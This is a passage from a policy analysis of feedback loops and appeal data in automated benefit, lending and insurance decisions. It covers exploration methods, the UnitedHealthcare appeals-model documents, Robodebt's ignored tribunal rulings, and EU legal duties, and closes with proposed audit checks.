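This is a sampling loop. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants, which work less well for non-native speakers. If these speakers stop using the product, its developers receive even less speech from people like them, and the next version may work worse for those who remain. In a simulation with 1,000 users, people left a platform when it did not recommend anything to them, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. One group shrank from 504 members to 89, and the remaining members were unusual because only the most interested had stayed.

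Appeals may also fall for good reasons, such as referral catching the errors first. A random audit of unappealed refusals distinguishes this from people giving up. If the share of wrong decisions among those refusals has fallen, people have less to appeal about, but if it has stayed the same or risen, they have probably given up.

A more direct test is to choose 1,000 refused people in B at random and offer them help with an appeal. At the original appeal rate, about ten of them would win without help. If the help raised the appeal rate for wrong refusals to 30%, about 26 would win. The agency pays for the advisers and the extra appeals, but it already owed most of the money it then pays out.

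People who never apply are much harder to find. They have no decision to audit or reverse, so the agency has to look outside its own files, for example by comparing the number of applicants in an area with a survey estimate of how many people there qualify. If the people who still apply mostly have simple cases or good advisers, the measured error rate will fall even though the system treats everyone else as badly as before.

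### What the exploration studies tested

Random audits are a mild form of exploration, which means acting against a model's best guess to learn something. Two studies, from 2024 and 2025, use lending as their main example, since a bank sees repayment only from the people it approves. In the simulated model loop, the recommender eventually learned about the neglected group because errors in its measurements pushed a few members over the threshold, whereas exploration selects such people deliberately.

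Keswani and colleagues set a budget for it. Let α be the largest acceptable share of bad loans among all approvals and *q* the share among ordinary approvals. For every *N* ordinary approvals, the bank may approve this many unfamiliar applicants:

*N* × (α − *q*) / (1 − α)

If α is 15% and *q* is 7.5%, a bank with 1,000 ordinary approvals can add 88 exploratory ones. Even if all 88 go bad, 163 of the 1,088 loans will be bad, or 15%.

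The experiment used data about 251,000 Californians, with an income above $50,000 standing in for repayment. The simulation ran for 40 rounds and started from biased past approvals. Approving an applicant who would repay earned 200, and approving one who would not lost 500. With fairness rules for both ordinary and exploratory approvals, the method earned an average of 74,100 a round. A fair classifier retrained on whatever data came in earned 71,100, and an ideal one with unbiased data earned 75,700. The standard error for the exploring method was about 12,000, so the experiment gives little reason to think that exploration raised revenue. The gap between Black and White applicants in the share of would-be repayers approved was 6 percentage points with exploration and 11 without it, but those figures are uncertain too.

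In *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) study a bank that approves everyone above its threshold, a random selection of people between the threshold and a lower floor, and nobody below the floor. They prove that without this random exploration, the bank overestimates the typical scores of both good and bad borrowers, which can lead it to set its threshold too high. The exploration removes the bias if each distribution of scores has a single peak and only one unknown parameter.

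In their simulations, the bank's starting estimates were one point too high, at 11 instead of 10 for good borrowers and 8 instead of 7 for bad ones. Exploration corrected both, and worked faster without a floor. By exploring further down, the bank approved more unqualified people but later rejected fewer qualified ones. In a test on census data, the records included only 1,080 non-White people with high incomes, and the estimate for them was still wrong when the data ran out. Adding artificial records corrected it. An agency could also have too few records to correct its estimate for a small group, however well it designs its exploration.

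The two approaches limit different risks. A floor keeps out the riskiest applicants but does not cap the share of bad loans. When Keswani and colleagues ran an earlier version of the bounded method on their own data, 35% of its approvals were bad and it lost an average of 14,700 a round. They are a rival team, though, and results for such methods can depend heavily on the settings.

Yang and colleagues also consider cheaper "intermediate actions", such as a very small loan. Some people who repay a small loan would default on a large one, so the bank learns more slowly, but under some conditions it loses less in total.

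### Why appeals differ from loans

A person can check a refusal before it takes effect, so the agency rarely needs to issue a risky decision to learn. It would get most of the benefits of exploration by reserving a fixed share of its reviews for refusals that the predictor rates as safe.

The agency's labels are less trustworthy than a bank's, however. Whether a borrower repays doesn't depend on what the bank's staff believe, while a ruling on a benefit claim is a judgment that the system's own answer can influence. Both exploration methods rely on the bank seeing the true outcome once it makes a full loan. If the agency's reviewers were careless, exploration would just produce more labels that repeat the system's errors.

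The errors are also in a different place. Bounded exploration covers only scores just below the threshold, because a bank loses more, on average, by lending to people further down. But the system refuses people in T with high confidence, so their scores would be far below any sensible floor and the method would never examine them. The agency should therefore draw its exploratory reviews from the whole range of scores.

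The idea of an intermediate action carries over better. An automatic letter asking for a recent payslip costs much less than a full review and would settle many cases in T. Like a small loan, it gives an imperfect signal, because someone who doesn't reply may still qualify.

### Leaving suspect cases unreferred

An agency might also explore by leaving some cases in T unreferred, to see what happens without a review. Suppose it holds out 500 of the 10,000. About 150 people would then wrongly lose a benefit, compared with seven or eight if reviewers had checked their cases. Appeals would later correct 24 of these refusals, and the agency would have about 25 reversals in total to learn from. If it instead referred the same 500 cases and stored the system's unissued decisions, it would record about 160 disagreements between reviewers and the system. The agency therefore doesn't need to withhold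 review from anyone to measure the error rate in T.

Stored decisions can't show how much referral helps people. Some people whose cases were referred might have won on appeal anyway, and some reviewers might take so long that applicants are no better off. Measuring the effect of referral requires a comparison with similar people whose cases were not referred.

Exploration in lending already raises an ethical problem. Keswani and colleagues warn that an exploratory loan can damage the finances and credit score of someone who can't repay it, while the lender gains the data. The borrower at least asked for the loan, whereas a held-out applicant loses a protection without knowing it, and the results will mostly benefit later applicants.

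Until the agency knows whether its reviewers can find the errors, a defender of the experiment could reasonably argue that these people are treated no worse than everyone was the year before. No published field trial seems to have settled whether reviewers can find such errors. The argument is weak once the agency has good evidence that its reviewers can, and has a reviewer free to look at the case.

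The best time for a comparison is therefore the start of the scheme, when there may be too few reviewers for all of T. If the agency can review only 5,000 cases, a lottery is a fair way to choose them, and it creates a comparison group without wasting any reviews. The agency should review the other cases as soon as it can and pay any arrears. It should exempt from the lottery people who would be in serious trouble after a few weeks without money, and review their cases first.

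Later experiments could use cases near the referral threshold. For a refusal with an 8% chance of being wrong, the expected benefit of a review equals its £60 cost, so skipping some of these reviews loses little overall. However, the agency saves the money while the applicants bear the risk of a wrong refusal.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after they enter use to eliminate the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or reduce it as far as possible (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers must also address any such feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures", but the paragraph doesn't say which measures are appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges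 and shortcomings in the Act's robustness rules for high-risk systems, which include Article 15(4).

The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed many of the obligations for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, which contains Article 15. For stand-alone systems, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education and access to essential services among the fields concerned, so a system that decides benefit claims in an EU country would probably have to comply by then. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August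 2028. Some systems already on the market may have longer under a separate grace period.

How the paragraph applies to referral is less clear. The agency's deciding system might stay fixed for years while engineers retrain the error predictor every January. Someone could argue that neither model "continues to learn", because people start each round of training and check the result. But this yearly retraining creates the loop in type T, which would return 3,000 wrong refusals to the deciding system without anyone changing it. An agency that wanted to meet the purpose of the rule would treat the two models as one system and test both for feedback loops after each retraining.

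## Why organisations may act on, ignore or exploit reversals

Tests for feedback loops help only if an organisation wants to find its errors, and it may not want to, because a wrong refusal saves money until somebody successfully appeals. An organisation that can predict appeals and reversals could use the predictions to stop wrong refusals. It could also use them to pay the people who would appeal and refuse everyone else.

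### Predicting errors and predicting appeals

An error predictor estimates *e*, the chance that a refusal is wrong. A model that predicts appeals estimates something else:

P(appeal | *x*) = *e*·*a*₁ + (1 − *e*)·*a*₀

If two refusals are equally likely to be wrong, an error predictor gives them the same score, but an appeals model gives a higher score to the applicant who has an adviser or has complained before.

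The effect also depends on what the organisation does with the score.

| What the model learns to predict | What the organisation does | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Which refusals are wrong | Has a person check them before they take effect | People whom the system would wrongly refuse |
| Which refusals people will appeal | Approves those claims and refuses the rest | Likely appellants, whether or not they qualify |
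| Which refusals reviewers will reverse | Strengthens the paperwork so that the refusal survives | The organisation |
| How many appeals will arrive | Hires enough reviewers | Everyone who appeals |

Suppose an organisation considers only its own costs. Paying a claim costs *V*. Refusing it costs nothing unless the person appeals, which happens with probability *q*. An appeal costs *H* to handle and succeeds with probability *w*. The organisation saves money by conceding in advance when

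*q* × (*H* + *w* × *V*) > *V*

If the claim is worth £2,000, an appeal costs £400 to handle and 95% of appeals succeed, the organisation would concede only to people with at least an 87% chance of appealing. For a £100 claim, the threshold drops to about 20%. Whether the applicant qualifies matters only if it affects their chance of appealing or winning.

Suppose the benefits agency could identify all 3,800 people who would appeal and approved their claims straight away. The table compares this with referring type T to reviewers who are wrong 5% of the time.

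| | No change | Refer type T | Concede to likely appellants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 3,800 | about 3,220 | 0 |
| Reversals | 1,780 | about 1,320 | 0 |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 8,400 | about 6,000 | 8,000 |
| People approved who don't qualify | 180 | about 530 | 1,800 |

An organisation that concedes has the best public statistics, with no appeals and no reversals, but it leaves about 2,000 more wrong refusals in force than it would by referring likely errors to people. Nearly half of the people it pays by conceding do not qualify.

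An agency can also accidentally build a model that predicts who will appeal, because an error predictor trained on raw reversals partly learns this. If the agency used the model's scores to decide whom to pay, people in groups that seldom appeal would lose benefits.

### What the UnitedHealthcare documents show

Staff at UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, discussed predictions of this kind in December 2022, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). The report, by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on internal documents from three insurers.

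The meeting concerned naviHealth, which had the same parent company as UnitedHealthcare and managed care after hospital stays for it. In an email, a director described the group's aim as "making the correct decision early in the process" to avoid appeals and reversals. The group had discussed using machine learning to collect better clinical information at the start, and using appeal data to identify cases that might lead to an appeal so that staff could act earlier.

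A second meeting followed on 9 January 2023. According to the email summarising it, appeals and reversals were frequent in post-acute care. The email ended with a question for later about whether machine learning could compare appealed cases with other requests and flag similar ones. The aim would be to learn what was driving the trends and what reviewers could do to "change the outcome of the appeal".

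That phrase could mean approving valid requests sooner or writing denials that are harder to overturn. Part of the January discussion supports the first reading. About 15% of naviHealth's requests still arrived through UnitedHealthcare's main portal, and a naviHealth employee said the company's own checklist made follow-up questions much less likely. A good referral scheme would ask for a missing document before denying care.

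The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations was more critical, concluding that the company may have been targeting denials likely to be appealed instead of wrongful denials in general. The timing gives some reason for suspicion, since the insurer's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 16.3% in 2021 to 22.7% in 2022. The staff also write in their summary that the group explored predicting which appeals would succeed, but the emails they quote propose flagging only cases likely to be appealed.

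The difference may have mattered little at an insurer that later reversed nearly every appealed denial for skilled nursing. Only the action taken on flagged cases would show the model's purpose, and the documents do not describe any such action. They also do not show that anyone built or used the model.

The investigation found related plans at two other insurers. In March 2020, a CVS presentation described predicting the volume of appeals as a "top priority", but the company never used the model. A forecast of volume could simply have helped it plan staffing. At Humana, a medical director recommended changes to denial templates because the criteria in them were the main reason the company could uphold denials on appeal. The changes also made the letters clearer and stated the official criteria accurately, so better paperwork can help both the patient and the insurer.

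UnitedHealthcare did not address the appeals model in its reply. A spokesperson said the subcommittee's staff had mischaracterised the company's clinical practices and ignored federal criteria that require closer scrutiny of post-acute care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*.

In an October 2025 letter, the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025) asked the company which predictive tools it used and whether its policy still barred AI from making final denials. The subcommittee repeated both questions in a July 2026 letter, without mentioning an answer to the first letter, and requested all records on the handling of post-acute appeals by 28 July. It did not ask specifically what became of the appeals model in either letter. Any replies from the company do not seem to be public.

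### How Robodebt survived 431 adverse rulings

The UnitedHealthcare documents record an idea, but its outcome is unknown. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clearer case. A government department lost hundreds of appeals over the same fault and kept making the same decisions.

From 2015, the Department of Human Services (DHS) checked the income welfare recipients had reported against tax records. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the system usually spread the pay their employer had reported evenly over the period of employment. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then earned nothing and claimed a benefit for the other 13. If her employer gave the whole year as the period of employment, the system would assign her A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she correctly reported no income, and DHS could demand repayment.

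The law tied benefits to actual income in each fortnight, so a correct ruling against averaging applied to every debt based on averaging alone. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system, according to the Royal Commission overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Commission was the public inquiry into the scheme.

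People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The Australian judge Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned averaging as proof of a debt, and about 114 that accepted it. DHS therefore lost on this point in roughly four-fifths of these cases. The Commission found that DHS carried out the tribunal's orders in the individual cases, obtained other evidence where it had to, and otherwise ignored the rulings.

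DHS could have challenged the rulings at the tribunal's second tier, which usually published its decisions, but it never did. First-tier hearings were private and their decisions unpublished, so later applicants did not know that others had won with the same argument. The Commission, quoted in The Canberra Times, said the Department of Social Services (DSS), which set the policy, "was shielded from the adverse publicity".

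The department explicitly considered this risk at least once. In May 2018, Kyrou reports, somebody recommended against challenging a ruling because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". DHS justified continuing to use averaging by pointing out that not every tribunal member had rejected it. But its own lawyers had reviewed adverse rulings and found no legal error in them. The department should have followed the rulings or, if it disagreed with them, appealed.

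Workload was another explanation. The manager of the appeals branch, who had not read a key ruling, told the Commission that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year (The New Daily, 2023). That may be true, but the 431 adverse rulings amount to only about 60 a year, and the lawyers who checked for grounds of appeal had already read many of them. Recording the reason for each loss in a single field would have let anyone count these rulings.

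Australian law already required the secretary of the Department of Social Services to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. The duty had no effect because nobody told the secretary about the adverse rulings.

The government conceded the first Federal Court challenge, brought by Ms Masterton. Government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging could not prove her debt. DHS could have argued the point and obtained a ruling, but it recalculated the debt as zero. The University of Sydney (2023) describes this as deliberately "gaming" the challenge, because without a debt the court had nothing left to decide. The government also cancelled the debt in the second case, Amato, but that case continued because of a disagreement about interest. It ended in November 2019, when the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt.

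This was the concession strategy, but the department needed no model to predict who would appeal because it could wait until someone sued and then cancel that person's debt. Most other people kept paying until 2020, when the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and write off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes a class action for some 648,000 people that added A$112 million, including legal costs.

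The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that both departments set up systems to identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended publishing first-tier decisions with important legal or policy implications. The Australian Government accepted these recommendations in full or in principle.

A new tribunal opened in October 2024. Under the bill that Kyrou analysed, its president must report systemic problems to ministers, and a senior panel can issue guidance that most other tribunal members must consider in similar cases. Kyrou is confident that these and related measures would prevent another Robodebt, but he acknowledges that the department could have avoided a ruling by such a panel. One obvious way would be to concede the case, as it did in Masterton's.

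An early test was discouraging. In August 2024, a decision by the old tribunal cast doubt on how DSS recalculated debts under a different method, income apportionment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) records that two months later DSS announced it would review affected debts using its own interpretation of the law. An agency is allowed to disagree with a tribunal, but people in similar cases then don't benefit from the ruling until a court settles the question.

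### What European law requires

Two European laws impose duties relevant to this problem. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms. The last column of the table is an interpretation, since none of these laws' provisions listed there mentions applying one reversal to another person's case.

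| Provision | What it requires | Does it cover similar cases? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | On request, human intervention and a chance to give one's view and contest the decision | No |
| GDPR, Article 5(1)(d) | Reasonable steps to correct inaccurate personal data without delay | Partly, if one reversal shows that other people's records are wrong |
| DSA, Article 20 | A free complaint system, supervision by qualified staff, and prompt reversal of unfounded decisions | No, the duty to reverse concerns the user's own complaint |
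| DSA, Article 15 | Public figures on complaints and reversals, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation | No, it requires reporting only |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from content moderation | Possibly, if reversals reveal a serious pattern |

Article 22(3) applies only when the organisation relies on a contract or the person's explicit consent to make automated decisions. A benefits agency would usually rely instead on a law that authorises them, and that law must contain its own safeguards. Whichever basis applies, a person's right to contest their own decision does not oblige the organisation to look for similar decisions.

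The accuracy duty would help people in type T. Once several appeals had shown that a data feed supplied outdated wage figures, the agency could hardly claim that correcting only the appellants' records was a reasonable step. But this argument would not have stopped Robodebt, where the calculation was wrong even when the tax figures were accurate.

The GDPR also requires organisations to process personal data fairly. An agency would probably struggle to meet that requirement if it used people's data to guess who would complain and then treated the others worse, although the regulation does not mention this practice.

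Under Article 20 of the DSA, a platform can't leave complaints to software alone. This gives each user who complains a better chance of a sound decision, but it would not have required Meta to restore other copies of the Colombian cartoon. A regulator could argue that Articles 34 and 35 require a very large platform to fix a matching bank that keeps removing lawful posts, because the bank threatens freedom of expression. However, those articles leave the platform considerable choice of method.

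The reporting duty also has a weakness, because Article 15 does not itself prescribe how to calculate an error rate. If the benefits agency divided its 1,780 reversals by its 100,000 refusals, it could report a rate of 1.8% when 10% of refusals were wrong. An organisation that conceded to every likely appellant before they appealed could report a rate of zero.

Neither regulation clearly obliges an organisation to apply a reversal to similar cases. Australia's duty of due regard came closer, but it failed because the rulings never reached the person who had to consider them. A stronger duty would have to specify who reads the reversals and what must happen next.

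### Checks that would expose misuse

The most useful check is to publish the error rate of unappealed decisions, measured by independent auditors on a random sample. Under the concession strategy, that rate would be 8.3% at the agency, even though nobody appeals. Auditors should sample approvals too. They would find that 1,800 of the 3,800 people the agency had paid to avoid an appeal did not qualify.

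An overseer can also test the deciding system directly by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in a detail that predicts appeals, such as an adviser's name. If the detail is irrelevant to the claim, both applications should get the same decision. Human reviewers may notice test files, so this test works best on the automated part of the process. The organisation should also have to tell the overseer what any model that influences decisions was trained to predict, what inputs it uses, and what happens to cases with high scores.

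Agencies should keep separate statistics on the cases they concede. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four Australian agencies and found that they made particularly little use of cases that settled before a ruling. It recommended that agencies report reversal, settlement and withdrawal rates to senior executives every quarter. In Robodebt, a run of settlements just before hearings, all on the same point of law, would have been a warning sign even before the court ruled.

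The July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare asks how many patients the insurer denied again after they had won an appeal for the same or similar care. That count could help measure whether reversals change later decisions. An organisation that doesn't apply a reversal even to the same person is unlikely to apply it to other people. There can be good reasons for a second denial, such as the patient's recovery, so auditors would need to read a sample of these cases.

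Figures also have to be detailed enough to show a problem. Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, while its rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% to 22.7%. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations therefore recommended that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, collect figures for each type of service and audit insurers whose denials rise sharply. CMS had earlier objected that so much detail could overwhelm the public, but that is no reason to withhold it from regulators. In December 2024, CMS proposed stronger reporting requirements and limits on insurers' use of AI, but it left them out of the final rule in April 2025, according to the subcommittee.

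Organisations would also find it harder to profit from wrongly refusing claims if more people appealed. In *AI-Generated Denials*, Ziegler argues for better public education about Medicare Advantage appeals, more specific denial letters and more disclosure by insurers. Better access to appeals raises *q* in the cost formula, so refusing a valid claim saves less. But people who are too ill or confused to appeal would still depend on the audits.

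Finally, a rule could require an organisation to respond in writing whenever reviewers repeatedly reverse its decisions for the same reason. The organisation would have a fixed time to apply the rulings to similar cases, appeal against them, or explain to an outside body why the cases differ. DHS avoided all three for years. An organisation could escape the rule by conceding every case before a ruling, so repeated concessions on the same point should trigger it too.
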